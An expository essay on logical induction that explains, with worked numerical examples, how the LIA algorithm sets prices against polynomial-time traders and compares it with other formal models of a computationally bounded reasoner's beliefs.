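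A program can compute a reasonable belief sequence, even though there are infinitely many traders to withstand and the reasoner doesn't know which sentences are true. Their program, LIA (for "logical induction algorithm"), prints a finite list of sentences and fractions each day.

LIA works because each trader has to submit a *trading strategy* on day n before the reasoner sets her prices. This strategy is a formula that gives the number of shares of each sentence the trader will buy at any prices she might choose. She can read the formula and look for prices at which the trader makes almost no money.

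### One trader and one sentence

Suppose there is only one trader, and it trades in a single sentence φ. At a price of p dollars it buys 1/2 − p² shares, where a negative number means it sells. At a price of $0 it gets half a share for free, and at a price of $1 it sells half a share for 50 cents. A share bought at p gains 1 − p if φ is true and loses p if φ is false.

The trader doesn't trade when p² = 1/2, so it can't gain anything at the price p = √2/2 (about 0.7071). This price is irrational, so the reasoner can't put it on her list.

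MarketMaker, the part of LIA that sets prices, lets the trader gain a little each day. On day n, it accepts any prices at which the trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences are true. The daily limits are 50 cents, 25 cents, 12.5 cents and so on. After any number of days, they total less than a dollar, so a trader whose gains stay within them can't exploit the sequence.

On day 10 the allowance is 1/1024 of a dollar, or about 0.00098. At a price of 0.7, the trader buys 0.01 of a share and gains 0.003 if φ is true, which exceeds the allowance, so this price fails. At 0.707 it buys only 0.00015 of a share and can gain about 0.00004, so this price passes.

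MarketMaker finds a price by trying fractions until one passes. The table shows what happens if it tries those with small denominators first, and the smaller fraction first when denominators are equal.

| Days | Allowance on the last of these days | First price that passes | Most the trader can gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2–3 | 0.125 | 1/2 | 0.125 |
| 4–5 | 0.031 | 2/3 | 0.019 |
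| 6–7 | 0.0078 | 5/7 | 0.0073 |
| 8 | 0.0039 | 7/10 | 0.0030 |
| 9–10 | 0.00098 | 12/17 | 0.00051 |

The prices approach √2/2 but never reach it. The calculation uses no information about φ itself, so with no other traders, the reasoner would come to agree with the trader even if the trader were badly wrong about φ.

### Why the search always succeeds

The search would run for ever if no price passed. To show that one always does, Garrabrant and colleagues define a rule for adjusting prices. If the trader buys shares of a sentence, the rule adds the number of shares to the sentence's price, and if the trader sells, it subtracts the number. The price never goes above 1 or below 0. The rule works, though they admit that adding shares to prices is odd.

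In the example, the rule moves a price p to p + 1/2 − p². It moves 0 up to 0.5, 0.7 up to 0.71, and 1 down to 0.5. A continuous rule that moves 0 up and 1 down must leave some price in between unchanged, and here that price is √2/2.

The prices of k sentences can be represented as a point in a k-dimensional cube, which is a square when k is 2. By *Brouwer's fixed-point theorem*, any continuous rule that maps this cube into itself leaves at least one point unmoved. The theorem applies because a trading strategy involves only finitely many sentences and MarketMaker gives every other sentence a price of 0.

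At an unmoved point, the trader does one of three things with each sentence. It makes no trade, it buys at a price of 1, where the rule can't raise the price further, or it sells at a price of 0, where the rule can't lower it further. The trader can't profit from buying a share for a dollar or from selling one for nothing, so it gains nothing in any world.

Some coordinates of this point may be irrational. But the trader's greatest possible gain changes continuously with the prices, so it stays below 2⁻ⁿ throughout some small region around the point. Every such region contains points whose coordinates are all fractions. A program that goes through all the finite lists of fractions will eventually reach one of these points.

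The program must also be able to check whether a list of prices is suitable. There are infinitely many worlds, but the trader's gain depends only on the truth values of the k sentences it trades, so there are at most 2ᵏ cases to check. The trader's formula uses only fractions, prices and a few operations such as addition, multiplication and taking the larger of two numbers. At rational prices, every gain is therefore a fraction, which the program can compare exactly with 2⁻ⁿ. Fixed-point theorems also exist for cubes with infinitely many dimensions, but a program searching such a cube might never finish testing its first candidate.

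The argument fails if traders may react abruptly. For example, a trader could buy one share of φ when the price is below 50 cents and sell one share otherwise. At a price below 50 cents, the trader gains more than 50 cents if φ is true, and at 50 cents or above, it gains at least 50 cents if φ is false. From day 2 onwards no price passes, so the search never ends. If the trader instead buys one share below 49 cents, sells one above 51 cents, and shifts gradually in between, it does nothing at 50 cents, so that price passes. Garrabrant and colleagues require continuous strategies for this reason.

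"Logical Induction" also mentions restricting traders to formulas made of straight-line pieces. If the pieces had rational coefficients, at least one exact solution would always be rational, because irrational prices arise only when a trader multiplies prices together. LIA would still need the approximation, though, because it rescales trades by amounts that depend on the prices.

### A trader that knows about "not"

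Suppose the sentence φ has price p and its negation ¬φ has price q. A trader could use the strategy of buying 1 − p − q shares of each, so that it buys when the prices add up to less than a dollar and sells when they add up to more.

MarketMaker checks four combinations of truth values, including the two impossible ones in which φ and ¬φ are both true or both false. On day 10, it accepts only prices for φ and ¬φ that sum to a dollar, give or take about a tenth of a cent. MarketMaker has no rule about negation and never uses theorems. The reasoner comes to follow the addition law because this trader would otherwise make money from her.

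But this trader makes no trades when the two prices add up to exactly a dollar, so the search may return 0 and 1, or 1/2 and 1/2, depending on which comes first. Only other traders can make the reasoner prefer one pair to another. Garrabrant and colleagues regard this division of labour as one of the main ideas behind their method. A trader can contribute by correcting one kind of inconsistency in prices that many other traders have helped to set, without having to predict whether φ is true.

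### Keeping every trader within a budget

LIA has to defeat every trader, so it combines them into one large trader and defeats that. It can't just add up their trades, because one trader's losses could offset another's gains. Suppose one trader gains a dollar a day from the reasoner and another loses two. Together they lose money, so prices that defeat the pair may still let the first trader exploit the reasoner.

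A second part of LIA, Budgeter, prevents this by limiting how much each trader can lose. It takes a trader and a budget of b dollars. Each day it computes the most the trader could lose in any world that is consistent, by truth table, with the theorems proved so far. If the day's trade could push that loss above b dollars, Budgeter scales the trade down.

For example, suppose a trader with a budget of $2 orders five shares of φ at 60 cents each on its first day. It would lose $3 if φ is false, so Budgeter multiplies the order by 2/3, and the trader buys three and a third shares for $2. From the next day on, Budgeter cancels all of the trader's orders, because the original order could have lost more than the budget. It does this even if φ appears in the database of theorems the next morning, in which case the original order would have gained $2.

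With a budget of $4, the same order would have gone through unchanged. Budgeter never changes the trades of a trader whose possible losses always stay below the budget. Every trader that exploits the reasoner has a limit on its losses, so some whole-dollar budget leaves all its trades unchanged.

Budgeter can check each of its truth assignments against the day's theorems because there are finitely many of both. It also has to determine whether a loss has reached the budget and then divide by the money the trader has left, and it can do both exactly with fractions.

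### Adding up all the traders

A third part, TradingFirm, adds the budgeted traders together. It first needs a list that includes every polynomial-time trader, but no program can determine in general whether another program runs in polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use a standard method, listing all pairs of a program and a polynomial, such as n³ + 5. On day n, TradingFirm runs the program for as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program has produced a valid strategy by then, TradingFirm uses it. Otherwise, the trader does nothing that day. Every pair then defines a polynomial-time trader, and every such trader appears at least once.

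The kth trader on the list joins on day k. TradingFirm includes a version of it with each budget of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and multiplies the trades of the version with a budget of b dollars by a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. For example, the weight is 1/4 for the first trader's $1 version and 1/32 for the third trader's $2 version.

If every version of every trader lost its whole budget, the weighted losses would add up to $2, so the firm can never lose more than that. If the tenth trader, with a budget of $3 and a weight of 1/8192, gains $8,192,000, it contributes $1,000 to the firm, and the rest of the firm can reduce this by at most $2. If the trader's gains grow without limit, so do the firm's. So if any polynomial-time trader exploits the reasoner, TradingFirm exploits her too.

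TradingFirm can write its strategy for each day as a finite formula about finitely many sentences, as MarketMaker requires, even though it includes a version of each trader for each of infinitely many budgets. On day n only n traders have joined, and TradingFirm can calculate a limit on how much each one's submitted formulas can lose. All versions of a trader with budgets above that limit make the same trade, so TradingFirm can replace them with one copy carrying their combined weight.

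### The two programs take turns

On day 1, TradingFirm produces a strategy and MarketMaker finds prices at which the strategy gains at most 50 cents. These prices are the reasoner's first belief state. On day 2, TradingFirm reads that belief state and produces a new strategy, and MarketMaker finds prices at which the new strategy gains at most 25 cents. Repeating this each day gives LIA.

LIA is a logical inductor because no polynomial-time trader can exploit it. If one could, TradingFirm would exploit LIA too, and the firm's possible gains would grow without limit. But MarketMaker keeps the firm's total gain below a dollar in every world.

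Suppose the first trader on LIA's list is the one that buys 1/2 − p² shares of φ, and the others do nothing. Its possible losses never reach a dollar, so no budget restricts it. Its weights add up to 1/2, so the firm buys half as many shares as the trader would. On day 1 a price of 0 passes, so the reasoner's first list is empty. A price of 0 also passes on day 2, because the firm gets a quarter of a share for free and can gain exactly the 25 cents allowed. The reasoner's prices are the same as in the table, but each comes a day later. A trader further down the list has less weight and takes longer to affect her prices.

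This delay can be enormous. MarketMaker keeps the firm's gain below $1, and the firm's other members can lose at most $2 between them. The kth trader, on a budget of b dollars, can therefore gain at most 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars. On a $1 budget, this limit is $12 for the first trader and about 6 × 10³⁰¹ dollars for the thousandth. If the thousandth trader earns ten cents whenever the reasoner misses a certain pattern, she could miss it more than 10³⁰⁰ times without exceeding this limit. She would still meet the standard, which requires only that the number be finite.

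### How bounded is this reasoner?

LIA shows that a reasoner with finite lists can meet the standard in principle, but Garrabrant and colleagues call its running time "abysmal" and say that logical inductors are not for practical use. They compare LIA with Ray Solomonoff's ideal method for predicting observations. No program can compute that method, but it has inspired practical methods that combine many predictors.

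*Logical Induction* gives no formula for how long LIA takes, because the time depends on the order in which one lists the traders and the fractions. But the search is clearly slow. With 30 sentences, it has to check 2³⁰ truth assignments, about a billion, for each candidate. Even if prices could only be in tenths, there would be 11³⁰ candidates, about 1.7 × 10³¹. A computer that checked a billion billion truth assignments a second would need more than 40,000 times the age of the universe to check every candidate. The search may stop early, but most days require prices much finer than tenths, which means more candidates.

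Some of this computation is easy to avoid. MarketMaker allows every combination of truth values, so the trader's best case is that each sentence it buys is true and each sentence it sells is false. Evaluating only that combination takes 30 steps instead of a billion. The shortcut doesn't work inside Budgeter, which must find the worst case among worlds consistent with the theorems. Truth values chosen separately for each sentence might contradict a theorem. Budgeter also writes a term for each of these worlds into the trader's formula, so the formula can grow exponentially.

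With one sentence, the reasoner can find a price faster by repeatedly halving the range from 0 to 1, keeping the upper half if the trader buys at the midpoint and the lower half if it sells. Against the trader in the example, this finds a price that passes on day 10 at the eighth attempt (0.70703125), whereas trying fractions in order of their denominators takes 93 attempts. For two or more sentences, nobody knows a comparably fast method that works for every continuous strategy.

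Cleverer searching can't make the reasoner as fast as the traders. If some logical inductor over Peano arithmetic could print each day's list in polynomial time, a polynomial-time trader could run the same program and learn each day's prices in advance. The sentence χₙ is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents, so the trader would know whether χₙ will be true. It buys one share if so and sells one if not. The trader fixes this order in advance instead of reacting to the market price, so the continuity rule allows it. It gains at least 50 cents on every bet, and by waiting until a theorem settles one bet before placing the next, it never risks more than a dollar. It therefore exploits the reasoner, so no logical inductor over Peano arithmetic runs in polynomial time.

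The reasoner is bounded because a program computes her beliefs, but she must do more computation than any trader she is protected against. I think this seriously qualifies the description of LIA as a model of limited reasoning.

The reasoner can't choose what to think about either. A sentence gets a nonzero price only if one of the traders admitted so far trades in it. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that no one can direct LIA to concentrate on Goldbach's conjecture, for example.

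### Admitting fewer traders

An obvious way to save computation is to protect the reasoner against fewer traders. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the construction needs only a list of traders and a growing list of theorems, and doesn't depend on polynomial time. One could admit only traders that run in linear time, meaning time at most proportional to n, and build the market in the same way.

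The reasoner would then lose some of her guarantees. If a pattern takes time n² to recognise, a linear-time trader can't profit from it, so the reasoner may miss it forever and still meet the weaker standard. She still has to search for prices that satisfy the remaining traders. The saving therefore comes partly from running faster traders, but mostly from the option of using simpler strategies, for which good prices are easier to find.

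The post *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* shows precisely how these standards are related. A market that withstands all polynomial-time traders also withstands all linear-time traders, because every linear-time trader is a polynomial-time trader. It even withstands exponential-time traders if we look only at its prices on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, where the nth day in the series is 2 to the power 2ⁿ. If an exponential-time trader could exploit those prices, a polynomial-time trader could exploit the original market by copying the first trader's trades on those days and doing nothing on the rest. It would have time to do this because the day numbers grow so fast that a running time exponential in n is at most polynomial in the day number.

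The converse is false, because a market may have excellent prices on the days in this series and nonsensical prices on all the others, and then its prices need not converge. Changing the class of traders therefore partly means changing how much thinking the reasoner does between consecutive recorded belief states.

For practical purposes, Garrabrant and colleagues suggest choosing a narrow subject and a small collection of constant-time and linear-time traders. One could then search for nearly stable prices using a standard approximation method such as gradient descent, which improves a guess by repeated small steps. They wrote in 2016 that experiments were needed to find out whether the result would learn to respect logical patterns.

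### Programs and faster relatives

Alex Flint's package *Logical induction in Python* implements the algorithm, with simplicity prioritised over efficiency. The user supplies each new trader, because going through all possible programs would make even a small test impractical. In the sample output, the first belief state gives "the sky is blue" probability 1 and "the sky is blue or the sky is green" probability 0. After the second update, the two values are swapped. The first state breaks the rule that a claim is never more probable than anything it implies. This isn't a fault in the program, because the standard doesn't constrain beliefs on any particular day, and one or two traders can't correct every inconsistency. The package is useful for seeing how the parts of the algorithm fit together, but such a short example can't test a guarantee about long-term behaviour.

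Another approach is to simplify the traders' orders. In *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) argue that prices in LIA are hard to find because orders can depend on many prices at once. In their own market, a trader submits a separate demand curve for each sentence and cannot buy more as that sentence's price rises. One can then find each price separately, at the point where demand runs out. They suggest that an ordinary stock-exchange auction would be enough in practice.

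The drawback is that a trader can no longer submit the order used above for φ and ¬φ, because that order depended on the sum of their prices on the same day. The trader has to respond to one price at a time, and Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh rely on trading to determine how the prices of different sentences affect each other. Their market also settles bets differently from LIA, so it isn't a faster way of computing the same thing.

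No faster algorithm with LIA's full guarantee seems to have appeared since 2016. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, still presents the original definition as one answer to how an agent with limited computing power should assign probabilities before a proof is available. Its example is an agent that has to estimate whether an opponent will cooperate. If the agent searches for a proof and doesn't find one in the time allowed, it learns nothing, but a probability can change gradually as theorems are proved.

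The clearest gain in speed comes from requiring less of the reasoner. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) study an agent that repeatedly chooses between options and estimates the reward it will get. It must test hypotheses about which option to take, and follow those whose recommendations yield the promised reward. An auction among the hypotheses replaces the search for a fixed point. If the hypotheses run in time proportional to g(t) in round t, the agent needs time proportional to g(t)q(t), where q(t) allows for the growing number of hypotheses.

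Such an agent can learn to bet on distant binary digits of π. If it can choose between a fixed payment and the value of the digit, it learns to take the payment when the payment is more than 1/2 and the digit when the payment is less, provided that an agent with its computing power can't predict the digits. It estimates only the reward of the option it chooses. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore avoid much of LIA's work, because their agent doesn't maintain a list of prices for many sentences, which would have to be consistent with one another.

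## What other models of a bounded reasoner's beliefs are there?

Someone who hasn't calculated the 10^100th decimal digit of π should think it about 10 per cent likely to be a 7. If no efficient method can predict the digits, a logical inductor learns to assign roughly this probability to a late digit being a 7, because a trader could otherwise profit by betting on how often 7s occur. But its probabilities are incoherent on every day. Other models involve different trade-offs.

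Ian Hacking, Daniel Garber and Haim Gaifman kept the laws of probability and weakened the logic behind them. Lopez-Wild uses full probability measures but allows only those that a program can compute. Abram Demski and Paul Christiano looked for programs that approximate coherent beliefs. In *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, Kosoy and Appel (2016) judge a program by its average error on questions of each size. Oesterheld and colleagues judge an agent by both its choices and its expectations.

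| Model | What represents belief | What changes it | Can a program compute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Probabilities that respect the implications she knows | Learning another implication | Yes, for a finite list |
| Garber | A measure over a language with extra sentences "A implies B" | Conditioning on such a sentence | Yes, for a small language |
| Gaifman | A measure over a limited stock of sentences | Conditioning, or enlarging the stock | Yes, for a finite stock |
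| Lopez-Wild | A computable measure over events | Conditioning | Yes, but conditioning sometimes isn't computable |
| Demski | The chance that a random theory contains the sentence | A longer search for contradictions | Only in the limit |
| Christiano | Probabilities that obey some of the laws | New proofs and observations | Yes |
| Kosoy and Appel | A fast program that estimates answers | More computing time | Yes, for some problems |
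| Oesterheld and colleagues | A choice and an estimate of its reward | Testing hypotheses | Yes |

### Not knowing what follows

In 1967 Hacking replaced logical possibility with *personal possibility*. Roughly, a claim is possible for a person unless she knows that it is false. She may know A, and know that A implies B, and still not know B because she has never put the two together. The laws of probability then apply to what she has ruled out, even if logic rules out more. For example, if she knows that A and B can't both be true, her probability for "A or B" must be the sum of her probabilities for A and for B, but it needn't be if she hasn't noticed the conflict.

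Every reasoner who understands decimals knows that the 10^100th digit of π has exactly one of ten values, so her probabilities for those values must add up to 1. All ten values are personally possible for her, so she may give each a probability of 1/10.

Hacking's rules also allow her to give 90 per cent to a 9 for no reason. His defenders can reply that ordinary Bayesians have the same freedom, since the laws of probability don't settle how likely rain is before she has any evidence. The reply seems fair, but it implies that the rules describe consistency and leave good judgement about unproved claims to the reasoner. In 2021 Richard Pettigrew developed Hacking's idea further, adding an account of how to respond to a newly learned logical fact and of when ignorance of logic is irrational. Lopez-Wild considers the two papers a compelling response to the problem of omniscience.

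Garber's 1983 proposal adds "A implies B" to the language as a basic sentence for any A and B. Because this sentence has no internal structure, a coherent measure can give it a probability strictly between 0 and 1. One rule gives it some meaning by assigning probability 0 to A, "A implies B" and ¬B all being true.

Let T be the conjunction of the axioms needed to calculate the digit, and let φ be the claim that the digit is a 7. Suppose the reasoner is certain of T, and gives "T implies φ" probability 0.1 and "T implies ¬φ" probability 0.9. Garber's rule then requires φ to have probability at least 0.1 and ¬φ at least 0.9. These probabilities must add up to 1, so φ has probability exactly 0.1. When she finishes the calculation and gets a 7, she conditions on "T implies φ", and the probability of φ rises to 1. She treats the logical discovery as ordinary evidence, as in Corfield's example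 of the cone, where the reasoner learned that a formula gives the right area for a ring.

The rule captures little of what "implies" means. It lets her be certain that A implies B and that B implies C while giving "A implies C" probability 0. Garber could add rules to forbid this and similar cases, but with enough of them she would again have to know everything that follows from what she believes. Even without more rules, she must recognise every tautology in the enlarged language, which is feasible only if the language is small. Garber had in mind particular scientific problems, for which a small language may be enough.

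Gaifman's 2004 paper, like Hahn's, limits the sentences to a finite stock, and it requires the measure to respect only what the reasoner can prove using sentences in that stock. The stock might contain the ten sentences about the digit and the theorems that exactly one of them is true, but none of the intermediate steps of the calculation. The measure can then give each of the ten sentences 1/10. The reasoner can find everything provable within the stock mechanically, by starting with the axioms and repeatedly adding any sentence in the stock that follows in one step, until nothing new appears. This takes at most as many rounds as there are sentences in the stock.

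Her probabilities therefore depend on the choice of stock. If someone adds the missing steps of the calculation, 1/10 stops being permissible, although neither the question nor the axioms have changed. Gaifman accepted this and argued that subjective probabilities do shift with context. That is plausible for a person, who may well think differently about a number after someone mentions one of its factors. The main difficulty is that the model gives no rule for which stock she ought to have.

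### Measures that a program can compute

Lopez-Wild's reasoner is an ordinary Bayesian whose probability measure must be computable. With finitely many outcomes, this only requires each event's probability to be a computable real number. With infinitely many outcomes, a program also needs a way to receive an event as input. Lopez-Wild's method covers algebras generated by countably many events, which include almost all the algebras statisticians use.

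In *Unprincipled*, Belot (2024) calls a probability measure on infinite sequences of 0s and 1s computable if a program can take any finite string and approximate the probability that a sequence begins with it. The measure for a fair coin is computable because every string of k bits has probability 2⁻ᵏ.

A reasoner could treat the decimal digits of π as an unknown sequence in the same way. If she uses a version of Laplace's rule of succession, then after seeing n digits, k of them 7s, she gives any later digit probability (k + 1)/(n + 10) of being a 7. A program can easily compute this measure. The first hundred decimals of π contain eight 7s, so after seeing them she gives the 10^100th digit a probability of 9/110, or 8.2 per cent, of being a 7. The first thousand contain 95, which raises the probability to 96/1010, or 9.5 per cent. She learns from frequencies, obeys every law of probability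 and revises her beliefs only by conditioning.

She can do this only because her model leaves out the fact that the sequence is π. If her algebra also contained the sentences of Peano arithmetic, and her measure gave its theorems probability 1, no program could compute the measure. A different computable measure gives probability 1 to the actual digits of π, but a reasoner who used it would be certain of digits that nobody has calculated. Computable measures therefore suit uncertainty about observations, but they can represent uncertainty about logic only if the model leaves out the relevant logic.

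Conditioning is also a problem. Lopez-Wild cites a theorem by Ackerman, Freer and Roy that a program can't always compute conditional probabilities, even from a computable measure. The difficulty arises when the evidence had probability 0 beforehand, as the exact value of a continuous measurement does.

De Finetti proposed a lottery in which every whole number has the same chance of winning. That chance must be 0, yet some number is certain to win. De Finetti thought such beliefs reasonable. They satisfy the addition law for any finite number of events but not for infinitely many, because the individual chances add up to 0 instead of 1. Lopez-Wild's main result is a proof that a computable measure must obey the addition law for infinitely many events as well, so no computable reasoner can have these beliefs.

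In the proof, a machine reads an endless list of facts about a set of numbers and outputs closer and closer approximations to the set's probability. Suppose the list begins by confirming that the set contains the numbers from 1 to m. The set's probability is 1 if it contains every number and 0 if it contains only those m numbers. The machine has to output a first approximation after reading finitely many facts, and whatever it outputs will be badly wrong in one of these two cases.

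This result depends on how the machine receives the set. Suppose it considers only finite sets and sets that leave out finitely many numbers, and receives each as a finite description, such as "3 and 8" or "everything except 3 and 8". It can then answer 0 for the finite sets and 1 for the others, so de Finetti's beliefs about these sets are computable. Sentences are also finite descriptions, so the theorem doesn't show that a computable reasoner with probabilities for sentences must obey the addition law for infinitely many of them.

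### Should rationality require only what a program can do?

Lopez-Wild uses the theorem to argue that if "ought" implies "can", people aren't required to satisfy a rule that no program can satisfy, because their powers are no greater than a program's. It doesn't follow that they ought to break the rule. Belot similarly finds it unsatisfactory to require finite agents to solve the halting problem, and compares this to requiring them to square the circle.

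Belot discusses the principle that rational people should match their degrees of belief to objective chances once they know them. One simple theory of chance gives each computable binary sequence a deterministic law under which that sequence was bound to occur. To be able to learn any of these laws by conditioning, a person must start by giving each computable sequence a positive probability.

No computable measure does this. Given any computable measure, a program can build a sequence by choosing, at each step, a bit to which the measure gives a probability below 0.6. At least one of the two bits qualifies, and the program can find one by approximating the probabilities closely enough. The first n bits have a probability below 0.6ⁿ, so the whole sequence has probability 0, even though a program computes it. Belot concludes that anyone who holds both the theory of chance and the principle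 has to explain how rationality can require something uncomputable.

Jennifer Carr defends norms that nobody can meet. She objects that less demanding norms excuse some limitations and not others, with no principled line between them. Most theorists forgive a person for having a small memory, but few forgive her for delusional reasoning or implicit bias, which she may be equally unable to avoid. David Thorstad replies that the line is between fixed and changeable features of a mind. For example, someone's working memory has a fixed capacity but changeable contents. On this view, what is rational varies with each person's abilities.

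Lopez-Wild wants the same standard for everyone, and so allows for no limitation except computability. This excuses very little. A program can compute the 10^100th digit of π, so a rule requiring everyone to know that digit would pass Lopez-Wild's test, although nobody can follow it. The test can therefore identify some norms that are too demanding, but it can't establish that a norm is reasonable.

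Lopez-Wild points out that Carr's side has a problem too. If rationality requires full coherence, then a careful planner and someone who consults horoscopes are both irrational, and the theory offers no way to prefer the planner. An unattainable ideal would be more useful with a measure of how close someone is to it, or a way of approaching it.

### Theories drawn at random

Demski's 2012 paper offers both an ideal and a way to approach it. Like Sam Eisenstat's method, Demski's draws sentences at random, but it discards any sentence that is inconsistent with the axioms and the sentences already kept, even if truth tables reveal no conflict. Short sentences are more likely to come up than long ones, but every sentence comes up eventually. If the process discards φ, the axioms and the sentences kept so far must refute φ, so the process will keep ¬φ when that comes up. The kept sentences therefore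 form a complete and consistent theory, and Demski defines the probability of φ as the chance that this theory contains φ.

These probabilities are coherent because they are averages over consistent theories. For the same reason, no program can compute them over Peano arithmetic. But Demski showed that a program can approximate them, and one way to do so yields a computable belief sequence. On day n, the program takes all sentences of up to 20n characters and goes through every order in which they could first come up, weighting each order by its probability. It can't test consistency fully, so it discards a sentence only if truth tables reveal a conflict with sentences already kept or with theorems that have proofs of at most n characters. Any inconsistency it misses shows up on some later day, and the probability of each sentence converges to Demski's value.

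The reasoner's beliefs can converge without her learning anything in good time. She misses the same pattern as the proof lister. On day n, the sentence "1+1+…+1 is even" is too long to appear in any theorem on the program's list, whether it has 2n ones (and is true) or 2n + 1 (and is false). The truth tables therefore allow either truth value for both sentences. If the random draw is equally likely to produce a sentence or its negation, each gets a probability of about 1/2. The same thing happens with a new pair every day after that. Randomly drawing the general law that an even number of ones has an even sum doesn't help, because the theorem connecting the law to the new sentence is also too long.

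The procedure does better on the digit of π. There are fairly short proofs that exactly one of the ten values is correct. Once the program has found them, each of the ten sentences gets probability 1/10 by symmetry, provided they are equally likely to come up. The reasoner reaches the right number without looking at any digits. But the procedure doesn't guarantee that her probability for 7 would move towards 1/2 if half of the digits she had calculated were 7s.

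In Demski's defence, he was defining a prior, which is a starting point for learning, and his prior meets a requirement that many others do not. The requirement is that every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list must have a probability above 0. Peano arithmetic, for example, has infinitely many axioms. A reasoner who was 99 per cent sure of each one, independently of the rest, would give the first thousand together a probability of about 0.00004, and all of them together a probability of 0. Garrabrant and colleagues credit Demski with the first formal statement of the requirement. Logical inductors also meet it, and they learn patterns before proofs of them are found.

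Christiano wanted an algorithm fast enough to use, so his 2014 proposal assigns probabilities to sentences but enforces only some of the laws of probability. For instance, a program might require P(φ) = P(φ ∧ ψ) + P(φ ∧ ¬ψ) for a limited collection of pairs of sentences φ and ψ. Each requirement is a linear equation, and a computer can quickly find numbers that satisfy thousands of linear equations. But checking full coherence is NP-complete, even for propositional logic alone. Christiano also wanted physical observations to count as evidence for mathematical claims, as a calculator's display does.

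Garrabrant and colleagues make the same objection to Christiano's rules as to Hacking's, that they allow too many different probabilities before there is a proof. An extra rule for choosing among the permitted probabilities can help. For the digit of π, a rule that favours spreading probability evenly gives each possible value 1/10. As with Demski's prior, though, that probability would not depend on the digits she had already calculated.

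### Estimates for questions of each size

Kosoy and Appel begin with a friend who sees 7614829 on a number plate and offers to bet you, at ten to one, that it is composite. The method that gave the odds on 2047 puts the chance that this number is prime at about 22 per cent, so the bet is worth taking. The number is in fact composite (271 × 28099), so you would lose.

They doubt that every sentence deserves such a probability. A bet on the number plate will be settled within a predictable time, but a bet that no odd perfect numbers exist might never be settled. The usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) presented their work as a framework for reasoning under logical uncertainty, but the framework doesn't aim to cover all the sentences of a formal language.

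Their framework groups questions by size. For each size k, a probability distribution determines how often each question comes up. An estimator is a program that receives k and a question and returns a fraction, in a time that grows at most polynomially with k. Its error on a yes-or-no question is the square of the difference between its estimate and the right answer, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. An estimator is *optimal* if no other polynomial-time estimator has a noticeably smaller average error as k grows. (In one version, "noticeably" means by more than an amount that shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k², 1/k³ and so on.)

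Suppose each question of size k is whether the nth digit of π is a 7, where n is a random k-digit number. If a tenth of the digits at these positions are 7s, three simple estimators have the following errors.

| Estimate | Error if the digit is a 7 | Error if it isn't | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 1/10 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |

Always answering 1/10 is best of the three. If no polynomial-time program can predict the digits noticeably better, it is optimal.

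Now suppose there is only one question of each size: whether the 10^k-th digit is a 7. For each k, either the program that always answers 0 or the one that always answers 1 is exactly right. An optimal estimator has to do nearly as well as both at every large size, so its error must shrink to almost nothing. Always answering 1/10 no longer qualifies, since its error is never below 0.01. If no polynomial-time program can find these digits, no optimal estimator exists. Kosoy and Appel prove this for any problem whose answer depends only on the size.

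So the same sentence about the 10^100th digit has a sensible estimate in one series of questions and none in the other. This may seem a serious objection, because a person with a single question doesn't know which series it belongs to. Once the series is fixed, any two estimators that are optimal in a slightly stricter sense give almost the same answers on average, which partly answers the objection. But the user still has to choose the series, much as the user chooses the stock in Gaifman's model.

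Kosoy and Appel also show that optimal estimates behave like probabilities, even though the definitions don't require it. Under the stricter definition, if two claims can't both be true, the sum of their optimal estimators is an optimal estimator for the claim that one or the other is true. With some further assumptions, the estimates are well calibrated, meaning that about 30 per cent of the claims with estimates near 0.3 are true.

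Their best existence result covers problems for which a program can efficiently produce random questions together with answers that are right on average. For example, people who can't factorise a large number can still multiply primes to make one whose factors they know. For such problems, an estimator can try all short programs on a batch of questions with answers, pick the one with the smallest error, and run it on the new question. With more computing time, it tries longer programs on more examples, so its estimate for the same question may change, which is the closest their theory comes to a reasoner changing its mind.

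For other kinds of problems, they prove that optimal estimators exist if each size comes with a short string of *advice*, which someone has to work out beforehand. The program is fast once it has the advice, but finding the advice may take a very long time or be impossible for any program. In the series with one digit of each size, the advice could be the answer.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory of logical inductors gives no upper bounds on a bounded reasoner's abilities and no practical estimate of the computation a task requires. An optimal estimator does give an upper bound, because no reasoner restricted to polynomial time can have a noticeably smaller error on the same problem.

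### Beliefs that guide choices

Oesterheld and colleagues replace belief in sentences with estimates of the rewards that choices bring. Their standard for testing hypotheses about these rewards has two parts. First, the agent's estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis predicts a higher reward than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have tested the choices it recommends. The total amount by which the rewards in those tests fall short of the predictions must grow without limit.

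Suppose that in every round the agent can take either 8 cents or a ticket that pays a dollar if some new, distant digit of π is a 7. One hypothesis recommends the ticket and promises 9 cents. If the agent can't predict the digits, its tests of this advice will bring in about 10 cents each. This is more than the hypothesis promised, so from some round onwards the agent's estimate of its reward must be at least 9 cents. The same argument works for any promise below 10 cents. Since the agent must not overestimate, its average reward must also reach 10 cents, which requires taking the ticket in nearly every round. If the alternative paid 12 cents, a hypothesis that recommended it and promised 12 cents would always deliver the promised reward, and the agent would learn to take the 12 cents instead of the ticket.

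Their algorithm keeps a balance for each hypothesis and holds an auction in every round. Hypotheses bid the reward they promise, up to their balance. The winner pays its bid, determines the agent's choice, and collects the reward. A hypothesis that promises 50 cents for the ticket loses about 40 cents each time it wins, so its balance is soon too low to bid that much. To give it further chances, the algorithm could pay the ith hypothesis an allowance of 1/(n·i²) in round n. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit over the rounds, so the agent never stops testing one that keeps outbidding it. But the allowances in round n add up to only about 1.64/n, which shrinks towards 0, and so does the average amount by which the agent can overestimate its rewards.

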